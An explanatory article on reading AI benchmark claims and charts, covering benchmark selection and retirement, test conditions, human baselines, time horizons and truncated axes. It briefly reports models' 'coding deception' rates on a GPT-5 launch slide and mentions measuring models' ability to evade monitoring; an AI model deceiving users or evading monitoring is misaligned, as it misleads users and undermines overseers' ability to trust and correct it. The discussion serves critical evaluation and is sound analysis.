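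This is the best available evidence that reported benchmarks don't greatly inflate AI progress, but it is weaker evidence that they don't inflate it at all. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, and the difference it found was in the direction of inflation. A gap of 0.12 units can also look large on a chart of a single benchmark. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, it would raise a model's score from 50% to 59%.

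The definition is also broad, because a benchmark counts as reported for every model once one company has published one result on it. Suppose a company highlights a mathematics benchmark for one model and a programming benchmark for the next, because those were the best results each time. Both benchmarks would count as reported for both models, so the test would not detect the switch. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, funded the work and employs two of its five authors, though the code is public and others can rerun it.

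So readers have little reason to assume that the benchmarks companies favour are badly unrepresentative as a group. The benchmarks in a particular announcement still need checking, and the simplest check is to see which ones the company has dropped since its previous announcement.

### When a company retires a benchmark

A benchmark can be missing from a chart for a good reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains one such reason in unusual detail. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its repair satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI created this version by having engineers screen 1,699 problems from an earlier one. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only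 from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test was responsible.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests required a detail missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for.

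Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If they were all impossible, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, even if the 362 problems OpenAI didn't audit had no faults. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% looks small against a maximum of 100%, because it removes about a quarter of the remaining failures, but against 83.6% it removes more than two-thirds. The line would then be flattening because of faults in the test, so it wouldn't be evidence of a slowdown.

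The benchmark's other fault is that its problems and solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. This could explain why some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over as many as 15 turns, using different approaches to draw out what they remembered. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem in some cases. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores.

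Outside evidence supports the complaint about faulty tests. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major problems in 25.7% of all the tasks and 14.1% of the coding tasks. Without looking at OpenAI's post, it flagged both problems that OpenAI had used as examples of bad tests. Removing flawed tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of the models. The auditor also makes mistakes. Only 58% of its findings in an earlier run closely matched the repairs that another benchmark's maintainers had proposed, though some of the rest were real faults that the maintainers had not listed.

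OpenAI therefore had good reasons to stop using the benchmark, and it counted its own models among the contaminated ones. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. But changing the test breaks the trend line, as the formula behind the composite index shows. Suppose two successive models have capabilities of 2.4 and 2.675, a difference of six months at the usual pace. If both benchmarks have a slope of 3, the models score 77% and 88% on an old benchmark with difficulty 2, and 43% and 63% on a harder one with difficulty 2.5.

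A chart that plots the first model's score on the old benchmark and the second model's score on the new one shows a fall of 14 points. A chart that uses only the new benchmark shows a gain of 20 points, while one that uses only the old benchmark would show a gain of 11. All three charts compare the same two models. Anyone who claims that progress sped up after a switch in benchmarks needs to show results for the same models on both.

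Removing the 82 flawed problems and rescoring old models on the rest would have preserved more of the history, but it would not have fixed the contamination, which also affects sound problems. OpenAI could still have published scores on both benchmarks for several older models, so that readers could connect the two lines. Its post argues for switching but doesn't include those scores.

### Choosing a yardstick for limits on AI

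Benchmarks that must be replaced every year or two are a poor basis for long-term policy. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity instead. The company's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

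loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Lower is better for both, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

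overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the OpenAI model that began to produce major results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and sees a steep acceleration in OpenAI's losses during 2026.

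The argument for the measure is that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In Pachocki's view, the many later techniques mostly harness what pretraining has produced. Using a single number for pretraining also avoids arguments about which of 231 benchmarks to include. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called the measure "a good candidate for one such metric" and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures useful to its competitors.

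Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

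Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to success. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used to show how much loss leaves out. The index combines measures of capability, and a higher score is better.

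| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed, so a chart of the index would show a large jump and a chart of loss would show almost no progress. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140. The model with the lowest loss does not have the highest index score. If developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.90, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index.

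Kaplan's other two objections are about using loss as a target. A developer can change the measured loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. A limit on loss alone would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

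The two positions are closer than the headlines suggest, because Pachocki's limits would also use other measurements. Still, the figures for o1 and o3 are a serious problem for any scheme that relies mainly on loss. A capability index would have caught those models, but someone would again have to choose the benchmarks, and a company that wanted to stay under a limit would have a reason to choose ones on which its models do badly.

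Outsiders can't easily check the loss figures either. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen 2026) explains that OpenAI calculates its losses on its own internal source code. Anthropic also uses its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company doesn't mean the same as 0.8 at the other, and only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor key figures. A shared limit would also require a common set of private text for testing every company's models.

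## Checking which systems, tasks and human baselines are compared

Two companies can use the same benchmark but test their models differently. Companies usually run benchmarks themselves, so they decide which rivals to list, how many attempts a model gets, what tools it can use and sometimes which questions to leave out. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) found that developers often produced their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, in ways that made them hard to compare. Mai and Liang therefore tested models with the same simple prompts and published all the prompts and answers.

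### Rivals, attempts and tools

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) calls GPT-5 state-of-the-art on key coding benchmarks, but its results table compares the model only with seven other OpenAI models. The table shows that GPT-5 beat its predecessors. To check the state-of-the-art claim, readers have to find competing models' scores themselves.

Some companies do list rivals that beat them. xAI's launch page for Grok 4.6 compared four models on ten benchmarks, and Onyx Digital Intelligence counted a competitor in first place on seven of them (*The table was honest*). For rivals, xAI used the best score it could find, whether the rival or someone else had published it, so the test conditions may differ, but this method favours the rivals.

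xAI was less even-handed in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gave the model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition as 93.3%, with the label "cons@64". This means that Grok 3 answered each question 64 times and xAI counted its most common answer. With one attempt per question it scored 77.3%, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, while the rival in the comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, had 86.6%.

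Voting helps whenever a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose it gets a question right on 40% of attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. It will average 40% with one attempt, but the most common of 64 answers will almost always be right. This ability is real and may be worth paying for, but a chart should compare models using the same number of attempts for each.

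Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had also published misleading comparisons. Tech Edition pointed out that OpenAI had mostly compared its own models with each other. That is fairer to rivals, but it can still mislead readers about progress. If a company gives its new model 64 attempts and its old one only one, the chart exaggerates the improvement.

Access to tools can affect a comparison just as much. On Humanity's Last Exam, Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% when several agents worked together, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored 24.8% without tools. A chart could therefore show Grok 4 roughly level with GPT-5 or almost 20 points ahead, depending on which Grok 4 score it uses.

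The software used to run a model on a test can change its score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly after the group upgraded its test set-up in February 2026, although the models were the same. Epoch re-ran key models and removed the older results from its default chart. If it had only added new models to the old chart, some of the upgrade's effect would have looked like AI progress.

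### GPT-5 and the 23 missing tasks

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, based on only 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI left out the other 23, which it lists by name, because their reference solutions didn't reliably pass on its infrastructure. Miah (2025), in *AI Ethics*, counted the missing problems as failures, which lowers GPT-5's score to 71.4%, below the 74.5% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored.

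That adjustment is too harsh, because even a correct repair might have failed OpenAI's tests on those problems. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477 problems. If it had solved the other 23 too, its score would have been 76.1%. It would have needed to solve 16 of the 23 to stay ahead of Opus 4.1, and at its usual success rate it would have solved about 17.

Leaving out a few problems was also common. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic used 489 of the 500 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but all 500 for later releases. Epoch itself leaves out 16. When it removed those 16 from GPT-5 mini's published results on another leaderboard, the score moved from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI's list of omitted problems is longer, so the effect may be larger, but it is unlikely to approach Miah's 3.5 points.

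A gap of 0.4 points is two problems in 500, and each score has a standard error of about two points, so the scores don't support a chart titled either "GPT-5 takes the lead" or "Opus 4.1 is still ahead". Vals AI, which ran the benchmark independently, put GPT-5 first by 3.8%, but it named Claude Sonnet 4 as the previous best performer, so its result doesn't show whether GPT-5 beats Opus 4.1.

Miah's stronger complaint is about disclosure. He says the note about the 477 problems appeared a week after the launch, and that OpenAI added a similar one to its earlier post on o3. OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1% both at its own launch, four months earlier, and in the GPT-5 comparison. This suggests that OpenAI was already using the same subset before Opus 4.1 came out, which counts against the speculation Miah mentions that OpenAI chose the subset to beat Opus 4.1.

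### Llama 4 and the choice of version

A company can also use a different version of its model for each benchmark. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

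If one version of a model scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in conversation, and another has the scores reversed, a chart that takes the best result from each will show 80% on both tasks. Each number is accurate, but neither version achieves both.

LeCun's remark is imperfect evidence. He was leaving to start his own company, and he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites the remark and calls the affair an "admitted manipulation", but LeCun, though a senior Meta scientist, had not worked on the results. His phrase "a little bit" is also too vague to show how much damage was done.

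Meta had many versions to choose from. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there in March 2025, just before the release, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. Google tested ten on the main site. The Arena let companies test variants privately without publishing the results for every one.

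If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest score among them would still exceed their true score by about two standard deviations of the measurement error, on average. Choosing the best of many benchmarks has the same effect. Developers normally try many versions of a product, so the remedy is to retest the released version and publish the new score.

### Can outsiders reproduce the scores?

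Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on one leading model from each of eight developers to check the companies' own figures. The last column gives the standard error of Epoch's score.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
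| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

All eight differences are within one standard error, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. It also found no sign that companies had raised their GPQA scores by voting over many attempts.

The test would have missed small exaggerations. A difference had to be about four points for Grok 4 and six for Opus 4.1 to be statistically significant. Six of the eight reported scores are higher than Epoch's. Without Mistral's score, which came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed, the reported scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a standard error of about one point. That difference could easily be chance, and even a real one-point difference would be too small to change the message of most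 charts.

The result may not apply to other benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3 scored lower in Epoch's test than OpenAI had originally stated, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI had paid to create FrontierMath, and Branford and Kraft write that OpenAI and Epoch did not disclose this until o3 was announced.

Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 was roughly reproducible, but LeCun's complaint was about which versions Meta had tested on which benchmarks. A reader who checks only the accuracy of each number would miss that problem.

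### Choosing which human decisions to beat

The same thing can happen in comparisons with people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, describes a test of Claude's research judgement. Anthropic took real sessions in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when a researcher had started on a detour. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step.

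A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time and the newer Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

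Anthropic disclosed all of this, but gave the 64% more prominence than the 20%. The 64% is in the main text and in a chart headed "Can the model pick a better next step than the human?" Beside the chart, Anthropic explains that it deliberately picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement, so the comparison isn't like for like. The 20% appears only in a footnote, as a check that the judge wasn't just favouring Claude. It is good evidence of that, since a judge strongly biased towards Claude would have favoured it in both sets.

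The two figures together suggest an answer to the question in the chart's heading. If a share w of all research decisions are detours and the rest are strong choices, Claude's suggestion is better in

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of cases. If a quarter of decisions are detours, that is 31%. Claude would come out ahead more than half the time only if researchers went wrong in over two-thirds of their decisions. Many real decisions are neither clear detours nor clearly strong, so this is a rough guide.

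A second researcher of equal skill would also look impressive on the first set and poor on the second. Suppose the quality of two people's choices varies in the same way. The second person would do better 75% of the time on moments when the first person's choice was in the worse half of their usual range, and 25% of the time on moments from the better half. Claude's 64% and 20% are both slightly lower. The exact benchmark depends on how bad the selected choices were, so the comparison still needs a human colleague's score on the same 129 moments.

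The data are better suited to comparing one Claude model with another, the comparison Anthropic emphasises. All the models were tested on the same moments, and a rise from 51% to 64% is probably more than chance, although each figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives both numbers. He first mentions the 64% in a list of Anthropic's results, warning that the cases were handpicked. A few minutes later he gives the 20% and says that an AI was the judge. He describes the detours as the researchers' "self-declared errors", but Anthropic says only that it found the detours, so the researchers may not have chosen them.

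### What a "human level" line stands for

Many charts show human performance as a single horizontal line marked "human level". On MMLU charts, the line is usually at 89.8%. That figure is an estimate from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, and no person or group ever got that score. For subjects taken from real exams, the researchers used the 95th-percentile test-taker's score, such as 87% on the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such figure, they made "an educated guess".

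The line therefore represents an imaginary person who would be among the top 5% of candidates in medicine, law and dozens of other subjects. The researchers also tested real people without specialist training, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays for small online tasks. These people scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the chart had used their score as the human baseline, AI would have passed "human level" much earlier.

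The investment firm BOND used the higher line in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck for investors. BOND calls 89.8% "the generally-accepted benchmark for human performance" and puts the chart under a heading stating that AI surpassed human levels of accuracy and realism in 2024. The higher line was harder for AI to surpass, but BOND presented an estimate for experts as the performance of humans in general and drew a broad conclusion from one multiple-choice test.

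BOND took its data from Stanford's AI Index, which also covers tests on which AI was far behind humans. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a summary from the index, reports that the best AI system scored 35.5% on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, against a human standard of 97%. BOND's heading is cherry-picked because the slide doesn't mention such results. A narrower heading, such as "AI passes estimated expert level on MMLU", would have been fair.

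The humans and AI systems also need to put in similar time and effort. In the AI safety project that Anthropic describes, two human researchers closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week, and a team of Claude agents closed 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80. The agents' result is still remarkable, especially for about $18,000 of computing power, but the comparison doesn't show what the two people could have done with ten times as many hours.

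It also helps to check who graded the work. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on well-defined computer tasks that experienced professionals designed, drawn from 44 professions. Graders choose between the model's work and a human's. Wiblin says the best models won about 40% of the time when OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But people graded the original comparisons, and AI models graded the later ones.

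A panel of people might rate the AI answers lower than AI graders do. But Wiblin notes that, less than a year earlier, AI graders also preferred the human work, so the new graders can't account for the whole change. To separate the effect of the graders from any improvement in the AI answers, both people and AI graders would need to score the same answers from 2025 and 2026.

Changing the grader can be an improvement. OpenAI replaced the standard AI grader on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, because the old one often marked answers wrongly. It re-scored all the models in its table with the new grader, so those scores can be compared with each other, but not safely with scores that other companies got from the old grader.

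### A horizon of 444 billion minutes

Human baselines can matter far more than these examples suggest. METR recorded how often its human testers succeeded as well as how long they took. Fitting the same kind of curve to their results that METR fits to models' results gives the testers a 50% time horizon of only about 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5. In early 2026, a reanalysis of the data proposed a new measure, the task length up to which a model succeeds more often than METR's testers.

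The reanalysis rewrites METR's success curve, with d for the human time in minutes, as

p = σ(α + β log₂ d).

The intercept α sets the success rate on very short tasks, and the slope β is negative in this version. If α_h and β_h are the human values, the two curves cross at

d = 2^((α − α_h)/(β_h − β)).

This gives 269 minutes (about four and a half hours) for GPT-5 and 444 billion minutes (about 845,000 years) for Claude Opus 4.5.

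The result is so large because Opus 4.5's success rate and the testers' fall at nearly the same speed, with slopes of −0.40 and −0.38. The formula divides by the difference between the slopes, which is close to zero, and then uses the result as an exponent, so a small change in either slope changes the answer a lot. Opus 4.5's published horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes implies that the top of the fraction is about 0.72. The table shows how the answer changes if the top stays fixed and the difference in slope changes slightly.

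| Difference in slope | Task length at which the curves cross |
|---|---|
| 0.0186 | 444 billion minutes (845,000 years) |
| 0.02 | 69 billion minutes (131,000 years) |
| 0.03 | 17 million minutes (32 years) |
| 0.04 | 262,000 minutes (six months) |
| 0.06 | 4,100 minutes (under three days) |

Rounding the difference to two decimal places reduces the horizon by more than 80%. If the difference were zero, the curves would never cross and the horizon would be infinite. The crossing point is also meaningless as a description of work, because at 444 billion minutes both curves predict success only a few times in a million.

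METR has warned that its testers didn't have strong enough incentives to succeed, so the reanalysis also used a stronger human baseline. The fitted human curve gives a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded on 50% of those tasks, the human slope would be about −0.26, and Opus 4.5's horizon would drop from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. That is slightly below the 39.4 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the ranking of the two models would also change.

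The reanalysis cautions against taking the 444 billion figure literally. It defends the method on the grounds that the projected date at which AI overtakes people moves much less, from around the middle of 2026 to the end of that year. Even so, the choice of measure greatly affects the apparent pace. Over the period up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's own measure doubled every seven months.

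METR's testers were new to each project, so paying them more wouldn't settle whether they are the right humans to compare with AI. Wiblin thinks someone who knew the code well might need only a tenth of the time on some tasks. If that held for every task, a 12-hour horizon would become 72 minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same.

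## Reading the vertical axis

After finding out where a chart's numbers came from, a reader can check how the chart turns them into heights. In an ordinary bar chart, height is proportional to the number, so a bar for 60% should be twice as tall as one for 30%.

### The GPT-5 launch charts

In the August 2025 livestream introducing GPT-5, OpenAI showed a bar chart that was not drawn to scale. It gave SWE-bench Verified scores of 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) describes GPT-5's bar as having two parts, 52.8% without "thinking" (extra reasoning before the answer) and another 22.1 points with it. *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (FlowingData, 2025) points out that the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height, and that the 52.8% part was taller than both. If the bars for GPT-5 and GPT-4o were to scale with each other, GPT-5's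 bar was 2.4 times as tall as o3's, although its score was only 1.08 times as high.

Another slide compared how often the two newer models deceived users. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that the slide gave "coding deception" rates of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, yet o3's bar was roughly three times as tall. The wrong number was GPT-5's rate, which OpenAI later corrected to 16.5%. The bars were right, since 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5.

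OpenAI apologised for an "unintentional chart crime" and put corrected charts on its website. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reported that Sam Altman blamed human error by tired people working late. The evidence fits that explanation. The SWE-bench slide made GPT-5 look better than it was, but the wrong number on the deception slide made it look more deceptive than o3 on a test where it had done far better. A company trying to mislead people would be unlikely to make the second error. Viewers caught both drawing errors the same day.

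### Bars that start above zero

A chart can exaggerate just as much when every bar matches its label. If the axis starts at t instead of zero, the bars for two scores a and b have heights in the ratio

(a − t) / (b − t).

GPT-5 scored 74.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%. On an axis that starts at zero, the bars are almost level, with GPT-5's 1.005 times as tall. GPT-5's bar is 1.8 times as tall (0.9/0.5) if the axis starts at 74, and five times as tall if it starts at 74.4. The gap is 0.4 percentage points in all three charts and is small enough to be due to chance.

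Anthropic published a chart of this kind when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to Kellogg, the axis ran from 70% to 82%. The table shows how much taller Opus 4.5's bar (80.9%) was than each of the others, and how much taller it would be on an axis starting at zero.

| Compared with | Score | Ratio of heights, axis from 0 | Ratio of heights, axis from 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% | 1.04 | 1.38 |
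| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 1.05 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 1.06 | 1.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 1.06 | 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 1.09 | 2.42 |

In both OpenAI's mistaken chart and Anthropic's (the last row), a score 8 or 9% higher than another got a bar about 2.4 times as tall. OpenAI apologised for its chart. Anthropic's had an accurate axis and a correct number above each bar, but Trilogy AI's *[News Brief] Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* still called it a "chart crime" and redrew it from zero.

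The redrawn chart, with its axis starting at zero, can also mislead. Its bars for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 look almost the same, even though the failure rate fell by a quarter, from 25.5% to 19.1%. Zero also isn't always the right baseline, because random guessing scores 25% on some tests, such as MMLU, and the bottom quarter of an MMLU chart therefore represents no knowledge.

A fair starting point for the axis therefore depends on which differences matter and what the chart's maker wants readers to conclude. "Opus 4.5 has the top score on this test" is true wherever the axis starts, but starting it at 70 would make "Opus 4.5 is far ahead" seem much more convincing.

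### What truncated axes do to readers

Experiments confirm that cutting off the axis makes differences look bigger. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and colleagues, 2021) reports that 83.5% of participants across five studies showed the effect. It persisted even after the researchers taught people about it. PhD students were also susceptible, although those in quantitative fields were slightly less so when they had no warning. People who scored higher on a test of reading graphs were no less affected.

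Starting the vertical axis above zero can make changes look larger in line charts as well as bar charts. Common advice is that only bar charts must start at zero, because a line shows position and not length. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) tested this. Forty people each rated 48 simple charts on a five-point scale, judging how different the values were or how fast they were changing. The values changed by 12.5% or 25%, and the axis started at 0, 25% or 50%. Moving the start from 0 to 25% raised the average rating by 0.36 points, and moving it to 50% raised it further. Ratings did not differ significantly between bar and line charts. A line chart of benchmark scores on an axis from 70 to 82 therefore deserves the same suspicion as Anthropic's bars.

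Marking the truncation on the chart didn't clearly help. In a second experiment, 32 people saw ordinary truncated bars, bars with a visible break near the bottom, and bars that faded out at the bottom. Their severity ratings didn't differ significantly between the three designs, though the result was borderline and a modest benefit could go undetected in a group that small. In a third experiment, 25 people typed in the values of the first and last bars before giving their rating. They judged the size of the change about as accurately wherever the axis started, yet they still rated it as more severe on the truncated charts. Reading the numbers off the bars is therefore only a partial defence, and a reader also has to decide from those numbers whether the difference is large.

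Correll and colleagues argue that no starting point for an axis is neutral, so the designer has to work out how large a difference ought to look. They don't conclude that every axis should start at zero. One of their examples is a chart of global temperatures whose axis starts at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which makes a century of warming look like a flat line.

In Long and Kay's *To Cut or Not To Cut* (2024), starting the vertical axis above zero made little or no difference when people compared or estimated the gap between two bars. It made people worse at comparing percentage changes, but only when it reversed which change looked bigger. Suppose company A's score rises from 60 to 75, a 25% increase, and company B's from 50 to 60, a 20% increase. If the axis starts at 40, A's bar becomes 75% taller while B's doubles in height, so B's increase looks bigger. For these scores, the reversal happens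 once the axis starts above 30.

It is less clear that truncation changes what people decide. *Misleading graphs in context* tested line charts with accompanying stories on a representative sample of Americans. The story influenced their judgements more than the axis did. Truncation distorted estimates of percentages, mainly among people who had trouble reading graphs. This conflicts with Yang's finding on graph-reading skill, perhaps because Yang's studies used bar charts. The story's larger influence suggests that, with AI charts, a headline such as "AI overtakes programmers" may influence readers more than the axis does.

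Readers can notice that an axis is cut off and still not allow for it. In *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, a study of young adults in vocational education, many students mentioned that the axis didn't start at zero but drew no conclusion from it.

### Points, errors and odds

Where the axis starts affects how big a gain looks, and the type of scale can change the shape of the trend. For example, four models released a year apart might score 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5% on the same benchmark. Their scores form a flattening curve on a linear scale, but their error rates form a straight line on a logarithmic scale because they halve each year.

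| Score | Gain in points | Error rate | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | – | 20% | 1.39 | – |
| 90% | 10 | 10% | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 5 | 5% | 2.94 | 0.75 |
| 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 3.66 | 0.72 |

If p is the score as a fraction, a linear scale plots p itself, and the yearly gain halves each time. The title could be "AI progress is slowing". The error rate is 1 − p, and it also halves each time. On a log scale, where equal distances are equal ratios, it falls in a perfectly straight line, and the title could be "AI progress is steady". The odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and their logarithm is

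log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

They rise almost evenly, by between 0.7 and 0.8 a year. All three charts use the same four scores.

The best scale depends on the question. A gain in percentage points shows how many more of the tasks a model can do, which matters most if each completed task has a fixed value and a failure does no extra harm. The error rate matters more to someone who has to find and repair the failures, since halving it halves their work.

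It also matters when tasks form a chain. If a job requires ten of these tasks to succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently, the four models finish the job 11%, 35%, 60% and 78% of the time. The gains are 24, 25 and 18 points, so the model that improved the benchmark score by only five points improved the job's completion rate by 25.

Log-odds are useful for estimating an underlying ability. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark score is σ(α(C − D)), so its log-odds equal α(C − D). Equal steps in log-odds are then equal steps in capability C, but only because the formula assumes a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve would space the same models differently.

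The label "log scale" alone isn't enough, because the chart's maker may have taken the logarithm of the score rather than of the errors. The score rises by 12.5%, then 5.6%, then 2.6%, so a log scale of the score also shows a slowdown.

Both the error rate and the log-odds are sensitive to small errors and to chance when scores are near 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the benchmark's questions, a perfect model would score 98%, and the four models fall short of that by 18, 8, 3 and 0.5 points. This shortfall shrinks by a factor of 2.3, then 2.7, then 6, which would support a third title, "AI progress is accelerating". Chance can also affect the result, since the step from 95% to 97.5% on a 200-question test is only five questions.

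### Quantities without a ceiling

METR's time horizons have no maximum, and neither do revenue or computing power. If such a quantity starts at y₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is

y = y₀ × 2^(t/T), so log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T.

The second equation describes a straight line, which is how the growth appears on a log scale. On a linear scale, the same growth is a curve that looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply.

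For example, a linear chart of METR's estimates, 20 centimetres tall, might have Claude Opus 4.5 at the top with its horizon of nearly five hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 minutes, would be about 4 centimetres up, and GPT-2, at two seconds, would be about a fiftieth of a millimetre above the axis. Almost all the progress between 2019 and 2024 would be invisible, although the horizon doubled more times in that period than it has since.

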